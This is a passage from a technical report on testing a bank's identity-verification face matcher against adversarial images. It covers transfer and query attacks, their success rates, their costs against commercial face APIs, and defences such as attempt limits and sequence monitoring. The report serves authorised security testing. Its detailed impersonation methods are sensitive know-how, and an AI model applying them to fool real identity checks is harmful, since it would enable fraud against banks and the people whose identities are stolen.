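| Ghost networks | Adversarially trained Swin-L | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| BASES | Ordinary ResNet50 | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| BASES | Adversarially trained Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| LGV | Ordinary ResNet50 | 87.39% | 81.34% |

Similar gradients may explain this. Across 1,000 images, the gradients of adversarially trained targets were closer to those of adversarially trained surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different.

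However, defences described as "adversarially trained" vary widely in strength. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack by Zhang and colleagues succeeded on 50.9% to 75.7% of images against four networks trained with older methods. At the same budget, Djilani and colleagues found that no pure transfer attack they tested succeeded more than 20% of the time against their networks with standard adversarial training. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed as well as the targets, but a supplier's statement that it uses adversarial training is not enough to predict how often a transfer attack will succeed.

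LGV fooled an ordinary network about 90% of the time at 4/255, while the average attack on the cloud platforms succeeded 6% to 23% of the time with a budget six times as large. Differences between the experiments may explain the gap. The laboratory surrogate was another ImageNet network with a similar design, and LGV is newer and stronger than the attacks in the cloud study. The cloud platforms used unknown models, probably trained on different data. Tarnbrook's applicant is closer to the attacker in the cloud experiment, although he can use published face models and better attacks.

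### Which kind of model do KYC suppliers use?

The answer would affect which surrogate to choose and what success rate to expect, but none of these studies identifies any model it examines as a KYC supplier's, so the evidence is only indirect.

A supplier that meets both NIST limits is unlikely to use the kind of adversarial training that Yang and colleagues studied. When they adversarially trained several face models, accuracy on a standard face benchmark fell to between 85.0% and 91.3%, compared with more than 99% for most ordinary models. The benchmark has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so a matcher that met both limits on those photos would have an accuracy of at least 99.5%.

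That reasoning is weaker for newer methods. Djilani and colleagues argue that very large models with extensive data augmentation can now become robust without losing accuracy, although Bunzel's comparison of the models on RobustBench still found a loss. A supplier may have found a better trade-off between robustness and accuracy for faces, or trained against smaller perturbations.

The other clue is that adversarially trained surrogates did slightly worse than ordinary ones on the cloud platforms' gender task, by 2.1 points for female faces and 1.6 for male faces. This fits the pattern for ordinary targets, but the effect is small and the services were general cloud products from 2022.

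Tarnbrook can ask the supplier whether the matcher was adversarially trained and, if so, with which attack and at what ε. If the supplier won't say, the test should include surrogates both with and without adversarial training.

### Transfer between face matchers

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on face matching. They built their own testing library because earlier ones, including FaceSec for face recognition, didn't support all the tests they wanted. They used each of 15 ordinary face models in turn as the surrogate to attack the others, with ε = 8/255 and 100 steps for the iterative attacks.

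Adversarial images transferred well between models from the same architecture family and between models with similar training losses, such as ArcFace and CosFace, which both separate people by the angle between their templates. Images computed on FaceNet, which uses a distance-based loss and a different architecture, were the hardest to transfer. Small networks designed for phones, such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, were easy to attack with images computed on other models.

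Their white-box results suggest why transfer attacks can succeed at a budget of 8/255. For ordinary ArcFace models, the smallest change that achieved impersonation had a median of about 1.2 levels, and a budget of 8 levels is nearly seven times as large. By the linear estimate at the start of this section, a transfer attack on the median pair needs only 15% of the white-box effect, which requires the gradient signs to agree for about 58% of ‖h‖₁. For an adversarially trained ArcFace model, the median was 11.4 levels, so even the white-box attack would fail on most pairs at 8/255.

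These figures are more favourable to the attacker than Tarnbrook's test would be, because the study's ArcFace threshold is lower. For two strangers who score 0.15, the attack has to add 0.13 to reach the study's threshold but 0.25 to reach Tarnbrook's. Against Tarnbrook's threshold, the smallest successful change to the image would probably be larger, and the surrogate's gradients would have to agree more closely with the target's.

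The threshold also affects how hard impersonation is relative to dodging. Yang and colleagues conclude that impersonation is harder, but in their iterative white-box tests it needed a smaller L-infinity change than dodging for 14 of the 15 models. A bank would need to test both attacks at its own threshold to know which is harder.

The study is from 2020 and predates LGV and many of the other methods in this section, so newer attacks might transfer better between face models. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack beat six others on Baidu's cloud API, but it is an untargeted attack on object classifiers. Impersonation requires matching one particular face, so those success rates are a poor predictor for Tarnbrook.

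### Choosing surrogates for a test

No set of surrogates can cover every possible attack. Cox and Bunzel argue that it is infeasible to map all the regions of adversarial images that two models share, so a tester should choose surrogates that are likely to have different weaknesses. They recommend including some that are similar to the target, which are more likely to produce successful attacks, and some that are dissimilar, which may reveal weaknesses that the others miss.

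Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks respond to the same images. For each network, the tester records the internal signals for every image and builds a table of how similar those signals are for each pair of images. CKA compares the two tables and gives a score between 0 and 1. Two networks score highly if the same pairs of images produce similar signals in both, even if the signals are organised differently in each network.

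Cox and Bunzel cite earlier work in which most convolutional networks have similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57 with each other. They suggest treating a surrogate as similar to the target if it scores at least about 0.55, and as dissimilar if it scores about 0.35 or less. A test should use at least three surrogates, including at least one from each group, and preferably five or more.

The paper reports no experiment testing its proposal. It also says risk can be estimated by regression but doesn't give the calculation, so a bank couldn't learn from it how to turn results from five surrogates into a probability of attack. The results from the cloud platforms give a reason for caution about similarity in general. Pretraining made the surrogates more accurate, which might be expected to make them more like the commercial models. With pretrained surrogates, the platforms returned the surrogate's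 wrong label more often, by 2.0 percentage points, but their overall misclassification rate fell by 1.8 points. Mao and colleagues concluded that nobody has a straightforward definition of similarity that predicts transfer.

CKA also has a practical problem, because it uses a network's internal signals, which an API doesn't normally return. The supplier can calculate the CKA score if the tester sends it the surrogates. A tester who sees raw similarity scores could try a rough substitute by comparing every pair in a set of unaltered photos, which produces the table that CKA needs for the final layer. With 50 photos, that takes 1,225 calls, which Tarnbrook's permission doesn't cover. Cox and Bunzel's suggested cut-offs also might not suit a comparison of final layers.

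Without CKA, the tester can still vary the factors that affected transfer in the experiments. A reasonable set of surrogates for Tarnbrook would include ArcFace, FaceNet, a small network for phones, a larger network from another architecture family and an adversarially trained face model. Each surrogate needs the same face alignment and cropping as the target, because a mismatch can weaken the attack.

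The tester should choose the attacks before sending anything to the API. One way is to hold back each surrogate in turn, compute adversarial images on the other four and see how often they fool the fifth at a threshold that gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. This can reveal an attack that overfits or a mistake in the code without using any API calls, but it doesn't show what will happen on the supplier's matcher.

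Tarnbrook's applicant can then submit three different selfies for each pair, for example one made with an ensemble of the ordinary surrogates, one with the adversarially trained model and one with FGSM on a single surrogate. The tester should count the pair as a success if any of the three passes, because the applicant needs only one, and should also report each attack separately. Trying ten attacks on the API and reporting the best three for each pair would give the applicant seven more calls than the threat model allows.

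## Attacks that use the API's answers

Tarnbrook's second attacker has API credentials, sees the similarity score and can make 1,000 calls per pair. He can send an altered selfie, see whether the score rises and use the result to choose his next change, so he doesn't have to rely on a surrogate. The number of calls a query attack like this needs depends heavily on whether the API returns a score or only a decision.

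### When the API returns a score

An attacker who can't calculate the gradient can estimate it by finite differences. He calls the API once with one pixel value raised slightly and once with it lowered slightly, then divides the difference between the two scores by the difference between the two pixel values. This gives one entry of the gradient. A face crop with 37,632 values needs two calls for each value, or 75,264 in total. At ten calls a second, a single PGD step would take about two hours.

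Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost with natural evolution strategies (NES), which tests random patterns that change every pixel value at once. The attacker draws n noise patterns u₁ to uₙ, scales them by a small number σ, and both adds each one to the selfie x and subtracts it. With v as the portrait on the stolen licence, the estimated gradient is

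g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [s(x + σuᵢ, v) − s(x − σuᵢ, v)] · uᵢ

If adding a pattern gives a score of 0.153 and subtracting it gives 0.148, the pattern gets a positive weight in the sum. A pattern that lowers the score gets a negative weight, and one that makes no difference gets zero weight. The attacker then takes a PGD step, using the estimate g in place of the true gradient.

With 50 patterns, each step needs 100 calls. The estimate is poor because 50 patterns can't cover 37,632 dimensions. If the entries of the true gradient follow a bell curve, the estimated signs are correct for entries that make up only about 52% of its L1 norm, so a step has roughly 4% of the effect of a white-box step. But each step needs only 0.13% of the calls that finite differences would take, so taking many poor steps is a better use of the calls than taking one accurate step.

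Ilyas and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 0.05, or 12.75/255. The attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. It succeeded on 99.2% of the images and needed a median of 11,550 queries. When the API returned only the top label and its score, success fell to 93.6% and the median rose to 49,624.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) alters random squares of the image without estimating a gradient. It starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, with every colour value raised or lowered by the full ε. It then picks a square at random and sets the change in each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, keeping the new values only if the score improves. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. On a face crop, the paper's default setting would start with squares about 25 pixels wide.

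The shape of the changes matters because convolutional networks scan an image through small square windows, and a solid square fills more of those windows than scattered pixels do. On one ImageNet network, an attack using squares with a single sign per colour channel needed an average of 73 queries, while one changing the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own sign, needed 401.

| Network | Failures within 10,000 queries | Average queries | Median queries |
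|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

These results also use ε = 0.05, but any wrong label counted as a success, so they are not comparable with the NES figures. Bandits, a later method that improves on NES by reusing information from earlier steps, is a fairer comparison. On the same untargeted task, it needed an average of 727 queries for ResNet-50, ten times as many as the Square Attack. The median of 1 query for VGG-16 means that the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images for which the attack succeeded.

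Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested the Square Attack against gradient masking, using one of Mądry's digit classifiers and an L2 budget of 2.5. The network had not been trained against L2 changes. PGD with 100 restarts reduced its accuracy to 36.0%, and a single run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

With 1,000 calls per pair, Tarnbrook's attacker could take only ten NES steps of 100 calls each. The Square Attack tries a new change with every call, so the tester should run it first. The attack can be used on a face matcher with only the similarity score to measure progress.

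### When the API returns only accept or reject

When the API returns only a decision and no score, the attacker learns nothing from most small changes to a rejected selfie. At a threshold of 0.40, for example, the matcher rejects the selfie whether it scores 0.15 or 0.16. Label-only attacks therefore start from an image the matcher already accepts, such as a photo of the victim, and move it towards the attacker's selfie while keeping it accepted. The image becomes a valid adversarial example only once it is within ε of the selfie. Until then, it may still show the victim, whom the matcher should accept.

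The Boundary Attack, published in 2018, does this by trial and error. It proposes a random change that brings the image closer to the original and keeps the change if the classifier still gives the wanted answer. The rejected proposals are wasted. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejections as well. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** A binary search between the current image and the original finds the point where the answer changes. Each call halves the remaining gap, so ten calls narrow it about a thousandfold.
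2. **Estimate a direction.** The attack adds at least 100 small random patterns to the image at the boundary, one at a time. It adds up the patterns that the classifier accepts and subtracts those it rejects. This is similar to NES with every score replaced by +1 or −1.
3. **Move.** The attack takes a step in that direction, halving its length until the classifier accepts the result, and then returns to the boundary.

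A label-only attack starts with an image that already fools the classifier, so its progress is best measured by how close that image has come to the original. The table gives the median of the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Images and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 34 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
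| ImageNet, any wrong label | 14.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 84 | 56 | 23 |

With a budget of 8/255, the typical ImageNet attack that needs a chosen label would still count as a failure after 20,000 queries.

*Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Sign Flip Attack, which needs fewer API calls than earlier methods. Successful L-infinity perturbations usually change nearly every value by the full amount, so the attack mainly has to find whether to raise or lower each value. Each round uses two calls. The first tries a slightly smaller perturbation, and the second reverses the sign of a small random share of the changes, initially about one in a thousand. The attack keeps each modification only if the classifier still misclassifies the image. Without the sign flips, the success rate on CIFAR-10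 fell from 95.4% to 9.1%.

The paper compared the attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, with ε = 8/255:

| Attack | Any wrong label, 20,000 queries allowed | Median | Chosen label, 100,000 queries allowed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 55.5% | 4,764 | 11.4% | 57,336 |
| HopSkipJump | 96.1% | 2,883 | 84.5% | 41,205 |
| Sign Flip | 98.2% | 1,288 | 99.3% | 19,380 |

The Boundary Attack was at a disadvantage because it minimises the L2 norm instead of the largest change to any pixel. HopSkipJump's results depended heavily on the network. Against Inception-v3, it succeeded on only 19.4% of images when any wrong label would do and on none when it had to produce a chosen label. Sign Flip succeeded on 92.1% and 95.8%, respectively. A tester who ran only HopSkipJump could have mistaken an ordinary network for a robust one.

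Even Sign Flip, the better attack, succeeded on only 51.3% of images within 100,000 queries against an ImageNet network built to resist adversarial images. White-box PGD succeeded on 88.0% against the same network.

### Dong et al. and decision-only attacks on faces

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, made what they believed was the first attack on face recognition that used only the matcher's decisions. Their evolutionary attack starts from the victim's photo for impersonation and from random noise for dodging. In each round, it makes a random change, pulls the image slightly towards the attacker's original photo, and keeps the result if it is closer to that photo and the matcher still gives the wanted answer.

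To save queries, the attack searches over a 45×45 grid, which reduces the number of values from 37,632 to 6,075, and then enlarges the result to 112×112. It also changes only a twentieth of those values in each round, favouring the ones that have helped before.

Dong and colleagues attacked three face models, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace, using 500 pairs of photos for each goal. They reported the mean squared error between the altered and original images. The square root of that error gives a typical change per pixel value, which the table shows in levels out of 255 for impersonation against ArcFace.

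| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 12 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Boundary Attack | 36 | 24 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Label-only NES | 78 | 44 | 35 | 23 |

Label-only NES, another method by Ilyas and colleagues, makes up for the missing score by adding noise to the image many times and counting how often the answer stays the same. Dong and colleagues calculated that each update to the image takes more than 1,000 queries, which explains the method's poor results.

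These figures can't be converted into success rates at 8/255. An image with a typical change of 2.8 levels could still have some pixel values that change by 20, which would exceed the L-infinity limit of 8 levels. At 1,000 queries, however, the average error is so large that at least some images must exceed 8/255.

Impersonation required slightly less distortion than dodging when the matcher compared two photos, but more when it searched a gallery of 500 people. The ImageNet figures for attacks that must produce one chosen label out of 1,000 may therefore overstate the difficulty of impersonation in a one-to-one match.

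In the same paper, Dong and colleagues tested a commercial face-matching API run by the Chinese technology company Tencent. The API returned a similarity score, but they used only whether it exceeded 90. After at most 10,000 queries on each of ten pairs, the typical change was about 13 levels for the evolutionary attack and 33 for the Boundary Attack. Label-only NES produced no successful image. The commercial matcher was much harder to attack than the laboratory models, since the evolutionary attack reached a similar distortion against ArcFace after only 1,000 queries.

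A year later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested Tencent's API with a perturbation budget of 16/255, at most 5,000 queries and a lower threshold of 70. Sign Flip succeeded on nine of ten pairs, the evolutionary attack on five and HopSkipJump on two. With only ten pairs, nine successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Tencent may also have changed the model since.

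Later work on faces includes the 2021 dictionary attack and the 2023 patch attack described earlier. Recent label-only research has also tried to reduce the number of queries needed to attack general image classifiers. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) focuses on the early phase, when the image is still far from the original. It uses the edges in the pictures to take large steps and leaves the fine adjustments to methods like HopSkipJump. It targets classifiers with a fixed list of classes, so it may not save queries against a face matcher.

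### Starting from a surrogate

An attacker with a surrogate model and access to the API can combine transfer and query attacks. The simplest way is to submit adversarial images made on the surrogate first and start a query attack only if they fail. Suya and colleagues used this method to greatly reduce the number of queries the Square Attack needs.

A surrogate can also supply directions during the query attack. Computing its gradient requires no API calls, and the gradient is useful even if it matches the target's only modestly. If the two gradients' signs agree on components that make up 58% of the target gradient's L1 norm, a step has 16% of the white-box effect, about four times as much as the NES step that takes 100 calls. The Biased Boundary Attack uses a surrogate's gradient to choose better random changes, and Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that it needs far fewer queries than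 the original Boundary Attack. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) applies the same principle to a newer family of label-only attacks.

The number of queries a surrogate saves depends on how well it matches the target. Andriushchenko and colleagues also point out that query counts leave out the work of training the surrogate. That work matters little for an attack on a face matcher but could be substantial for one on the document check.

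In Tarnbrook's test, the attacker with API credentials should therefore begin with a few transfer images and continue from the one with the highest score. If the tester also runs a label-only attack, it can start from a transfer image made with a larger budget, such as 24/255, as long as the matcher accepts it. This image is much closer to the selfie than the victim's photo is. Every image sent to the API counts towards the 1,000 calls.

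### The cost of queries

An NES attack with 50 patterns uses 100 calls per step, so 100 steps take 10,000 calls. At ten calls a second, the attack takes about 17 minutes. An applicant who gets five attempts per application would need 2,000 applications.

| Published result | Queries | Time at 10 calls a second | Applications at five attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, any wrong label, 12.75/255 (average) | 73 | 7 seconds | 15 |
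| NES with scores, chosen label, 12.75/255 (median) | 11,550 | 19 minutes | 2,310 |
| Sign Flip, chosen label, 8/255 (median) | 19,380 | 32 minutes | 3,876 |
| Label-only NES, chosen label, 12.75/255 (median) | 2.7 million | 75 hours | 540,000 |

All four results come from ImageNet classifiers, so they indicate the scale of the problem but do not predict how a face matcher would behave.

Commercial face APIs allow very different speeds. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, list several limits, which the providers may have changed since:

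| Reported limit | 10,000 calls | Tarnbrook's 501,500 attack calls |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a minute (Azure Face, free tier) | 8 hours 20 minutes | 17 days |
| About 3 a second (Face++, commercial plans) | 56 minutes | 46 hours |
| 10 a second (Azure Face, default for paid tiers) | 17 minutes | 14 hours |
| 25 to 100 a second (some Amazon Rekognition functions) | 2 to 7 minutes | 1.4 to 5.6 hours |

At 20 calls a minute, Tarnbrook's test would take longer than the two weeks its permission covers. The actual time may also be longer than the table shows, because the Square Attack needs each answer to choose the next image, while the 100 calls in an NES step can be sent together. The tester can make up for this by attacking several pairs at once.

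Query fees are a weak obstacle to a single attack. Ilyas and colleagues cite an image-moderation API that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries in 2018. At that rate, 10,000 queries cost $24 and a million cost $2,400.

The limit on attempts is a much bigger obstacle in the bank's app, where the applicant gets only three. He also learns less from each attempt, because a rejection may come from the presentation attack check instead of the face match. If he can't tell which check rejected him, he may discard a change that had helped. A success rate measured over 1,000 calls to the raw API is therefore a poor estimate of his chances in the app.

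The tester should record the call on which the attack first succeeded for each pair, and report the success rate as a function of the number of calls. Suppose the matcher rejects 490 pairs before the attack, and the attacker with API credentials gets 49 of them accepted within 10 calls, 98 within 100 and 245 within 1,000. His success rates at those three limits are 10%, 20% and 50%. The applicant's success rate should come from a separate test of his best three transfer images, because the first calls of a query attack often only gather information.

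An average or median query count can mislead when reported without the success rate, because researchers normally calculate it over successful attacks only. In attacks meant to make Inception-v3 output a chosen label, Dong's evolutionary attack had a median of 15,362 queries and Sign Flip had a median of 32,210. But the evolutionary attack succeeded on only 4.3% of the images, and on that same easy 4.3%, Sign Flip had a median of 5,604.

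### What the operator can change

**Returning a decision instead of a score** makes an attack slower. In the 2018 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the median rose from 11,550 queries to 2.7 million when the API returned only labels. Better label-only attacks have since removed most of that protection. Sign Flip needed a median of 32,210 queries against the same network design with a smaller perturbation budget, less than three times the 2018 figure for attacks with scores. Hiding the score is still worthwhile because attacks that use scores have improved too, and because without scores it is harder to reconstruct a face from the API's answers. A bank that needs its own decision threshold can ask the supplier to apply it on the server and return only the result.

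**Limiting attempts** works best across accounts, because a limit of five per account does little if the attacker can open another. An impersonator has to match the same stolen licence every time, so the bank can count failed selfies per document number across all accounts. Few honest customers would reach a limit of five. If the matcher wrongly rejected 1 in 100 genuine selfies and the failures were independent, five in a row would happen once in ten billion cases. In practice, the failures aren't independent, because someone with a very old licence photo may fail every time, so the bank needs another way to check such customers.

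The supplier can similarly limit how many comparisons a client using the API directly makes against the same reference photo. A client with a legitimate reason to repeat comparisons, such as an authorised tester, would need a much higher limit.

**Monitoring for sequences of similar images** can detect query attacks because they send many slightly different versions of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) was an early proposal to look for suspicious sequences instead of judging each image separately. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), which also proposes such a defence, says that a successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries.

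*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes three approaches to detecting attacks. One converts each image into a short list of numbers and compares it with earlier images from the same account. Another, called Blacklight, computes a set of fingerprints for each image. The third checks for a run of images near the classifier's decision boundary, where the two most likely answers have almost equal probabilities. For a face matcher, the equivalent would be a run of scores close to the threshold.

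The two methods that compare images can raise false alarms when honest users send similar pictures, such as stills from a security camera. In account opening, the obvious source is an app that submits several frames from one short video. Separate selfies by the same customer differ more because her position and the lighting change. The bank could therefore treat all the frames from one video as a single attempt.

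Attackers who adapt to the monitoring have weakened some of these schemes, including Blacklight. A detection rate measured against older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a scheme will detect current ones. A supplier that offers monitoring should say which attacks it tested, how many calls each attack made before the system detected it, and how often it flags genuine customers.

Tarnbrook can measure the monitor's benefit on the staging copy by setting it to record alarms without blocking calls. If every attack triggers the alarm after 100 calls, the bank can look up the attacker's success rate at 100 calls, which would be 20% in the example above. The monitor would probably never detect the applicant with three transfer images, because he doesn't send enough pictures to form a sequence.

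## Telling a robust system from a weak test

Suppose Tarnbrook's tester attacks 500 pairs and the matcher accepts only 3% of them. The rate could be this low because the matcher is hard to fool or because the attack contains an unnoticed mistake.

Even researchers with full access to a model often mistake a weak test for evidence of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on gradient masking, which leaves attacks without useful gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more, although nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat one particular defence.

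Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collected the common mistakes in a checklist, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, that is still in use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites it when explaining its use of AutoAttack. The checklist covers white-box tests, so a tester working through an API also has other causes of error to rule out.

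### Image processing before the model

A perturbation computed for one crop of a face may have much less effect on a different crop, so the way a service finds, aligns and resizes the face can weaken an attack.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured this by using the same ArcFace model to compute and evaluate the attacks, so that only the preprocessing differed. The study ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 photos of 300 celebrities, using seven face detectors and four resizing methods. The table shows the success rates of one attack, LowKey.

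| Detector used to compute the attack | System uses the same detector | System uses RetinaFace | System uses OpenCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100% | 99% | 66% |
| YOLO | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| MediaPipe | 100% | 54% | 22% |
| Centerface | 100% | 53% | 22% |

The face detectors MTCNN, YOLO and RetinaFace crop faces in similar ways, so attacks carried over well between them. Success rates alone can understate how much a change of detector weakens an attack. When the attack used MTCNN and the system used Dlib, the average similarity between the original and altered photos rose from −0.58 to 0.56, but the success rate fell only from 100% to 96%. Testers should therefore record similarity scores as well as the number of successes.

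Perturbations also slightly shifted the detected position of the face, even when the attack and the system used the same detector. Detecting the face again in the altered photo raised LowKey's average similarity from −0.58 to −0.30. Croft and colleagues kept the crop fixed in their main experiments, so the table probably understates the problem.

The resizing method made little difference, except for the MIM attack. When MIM was computed with nearest-neighbour resizing, the similarity stayed at 0.87 or higher, even if the system resized images the same way. LowKey worked normally with that setting, so the MIM result looks like a failed run, not an effect of resizing.

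The study did not test alignment or JPEG compression. Its decision thresholds allowed a false match rate of 5%, which is 500 times NIST's limit. It also tested only dodging, so its figures don't show how much the success rate of impersonation would fall.

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied the same problem for label-only attacks on an ImageNet classifier. They measured the average L2 norm of the perturbation that each attack needed, so a smaller number means a stronger attack. These are the results for HopSkipJump when any wrong label counted:

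| Processing before the model | Attack ignores the processing | Attack allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | Not applicable |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

The nearest-neighbour result follows from the method keeping only about one pixel in 21. An attack that changes every pixel equally has an L2 norm about 4.6 times (the square root of 21) as large as one that changes only the kept pixels by the same amount, and 3.6 × 4.6 is about 16.5.

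Tarnbrook's L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so changes to discarded pixels don't use up any of it. The penalty may therefore be smaller than in the table, but the attack still wastes calls on fine patterns that are averaged out when the image is resized.

Running the attack for longer did not solve the problem. In tests of another label-only attack, the perturbation stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries and stayed larger than when the attack accounted for the processing.

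### Why this processing is not a defence

The last column of that table shows that adversarial images still exist when a system resizes or compresses its input. These steps look effective in the middle column because the attack searched inefficiently, so that column doesn't justify a supplier resizing and compressing every image. For resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues shrink the picture first, attack the small version, and then calculate the smallest change to the full-size picture that produces the same result. The attack that accounted for JPEG compression needed a smaller perturbation than the attack on the unprotected model.

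Keeping the processing secret gives little protection against an attacker with API credentials. On publicly hosted models, Sitawarin and colleagues identified common resizing settings with about 49 queries and JPEG settings with about 70. An attacker has to do this only once per system. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how a defence works.

With only three calls, Tarnbrook's applicant can't investigate how the system processes images, but he can make a perturbation that works with several kinds of processing. When Croft and colleagues averaged the LowKey attack's loss over different detectors and resizing methods, its success rate against the OpenCV system rose from 66% to 90%.

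White-box attacks can deal with the processing too. JPEG compression leaves a picture almost unchanged, so Athalye and colleagues use the simplest form of BPDA, which ignores such a step when calculating the gradient. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most scaling methods built to resist attack were ineffective against an attack that targeted the scaling and the model together.

When there is a processing mismatch, an attack typically works on the surrogates but barely changes the API's score. An authorised tester can ask the supplier which detector, crop margins, resizing method and compression the API uses. If the staging copy can return its crops, the tester can compare them with the crops the attack code produces.

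### Attacks that stop too early or lose their successes

In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues repeated earlier tests of published defences, using 100 images for each, and corrected the mistakes they found.

| Defence | Main fault in the original test | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks trained to differ | 10 steps of PGD instead of 100 | 48% | 0% |
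| Distillation, which makes the outputs extremely confident | Numerical errors in the gradient | 95% | 1% |
| A network with deliberately erratic signals | Noisy gradients and discarded successes | 67% | 9% |
| JPEG compression and a layer that distorts the scores | No usable gradient through either step | 85% | 1% |

The first row shows an attack that stopped before it had converged. The standard check is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks at 8/255 on photographs generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run 1,000. Transfer attacks run on the tester's own computer, so doubling their steps uses no API calls.

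Query attacks need a different interpretation because Tarnbrook's limit of 1,000 calls describes what the attacker can do. An attack still improving at call 1,000 therefore isn't faulty. Its low rate shows that the matcher resists this attack for 1,000 calls, but is weak evidence of what would happen after 5,000.

Too few restarts can also make an attack look weak. If each random start has a 20% chance of success on a pair, ten independent starts would succeed at least once 89% of the time. Real starts aren't independent, because the same pairs tend to be easy every time, so the gain will usually be smaller. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starts have worked well. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used three starts and kept the worst result for each image, which is the right way to combine them. In a query attack, restarts share the 1,000 calls, and the tester can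 use surrogates to check whether two runs of 500 work better than one of 1,000.

Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of PGD in four popular software libraries could discard a successful adversarial image, because they returned the image from the last step even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. This affected 23% of the images in the original test of the network with erratic signals. AutoAttack returned the unaltered image when it failed, so someone running a transfer test may submit an ordinary selfie to the API and record a failed attack. The libraries may have changed since, but measuring the perturbation in every file before sending it will catch unaltered images.

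*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient attacks by how well they expose a model's weaknesses. Testers can use the ranking to choose an implementation.

### When a weaker attack does better

An attacker with more information or freedom should never do worse than one with less. When the results break this rule, the stronger attack has usually failed. Athalye and colleagues list five such signs of masked gradients:

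- FGSM succeeds more often than PGD.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

The tester should compare attacks pair by pair, not just by average success rate. If the supplier's PGD and the API attack each succeed on 20% of pairs, but on different pairs, PGD has missed many adversarial images. Before blaming gradient masking, the bank and the supplier should check that both tests used the same pairs, pixel scale, ε, crop and decision threshold.

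An attack on a face matcher with no limit on how much it can change the selfie could turn it into a photo of the victim, so it should succeed on nearly every pair. If it doesn't, its search is getting stuck. Pintor and colleagues ran this check on six published robust classifiers. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of the ten images tested for every classifier, so they considered the published robustness figures unreliable.

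Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat these five signs as a sufficient test, although some masked gradients don't produce them.

The remedy is an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can fully automate such attacks, because each defence needs its own adjustments. Their successful attacks were still consistently simpler than those the developers had tried. A common fault in the developers' attacks was a loss function that did not measure progress towards the goal. In an impersonation test, for example, making the selfie less similar to the attacker does not necessarily make it match the victim.

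The random-noise control from the section on transfer attacks needs the same number of attempts as the attack. The applicant's three transfer images should be compared with three noisy ones, and a 1,000-call attack with 1,000 noisy images. For a white-box test, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 noise patterns per image. The supplier could run these without using the API.

If the attack does no better than the noise, the tester should run the same code against a face model with no defences. If the attack fails there too, the code is probably wrong. If it succeeds, the original failure may be due to poor transfer, a processing mismatch or a robust matcher.

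### Misread answers

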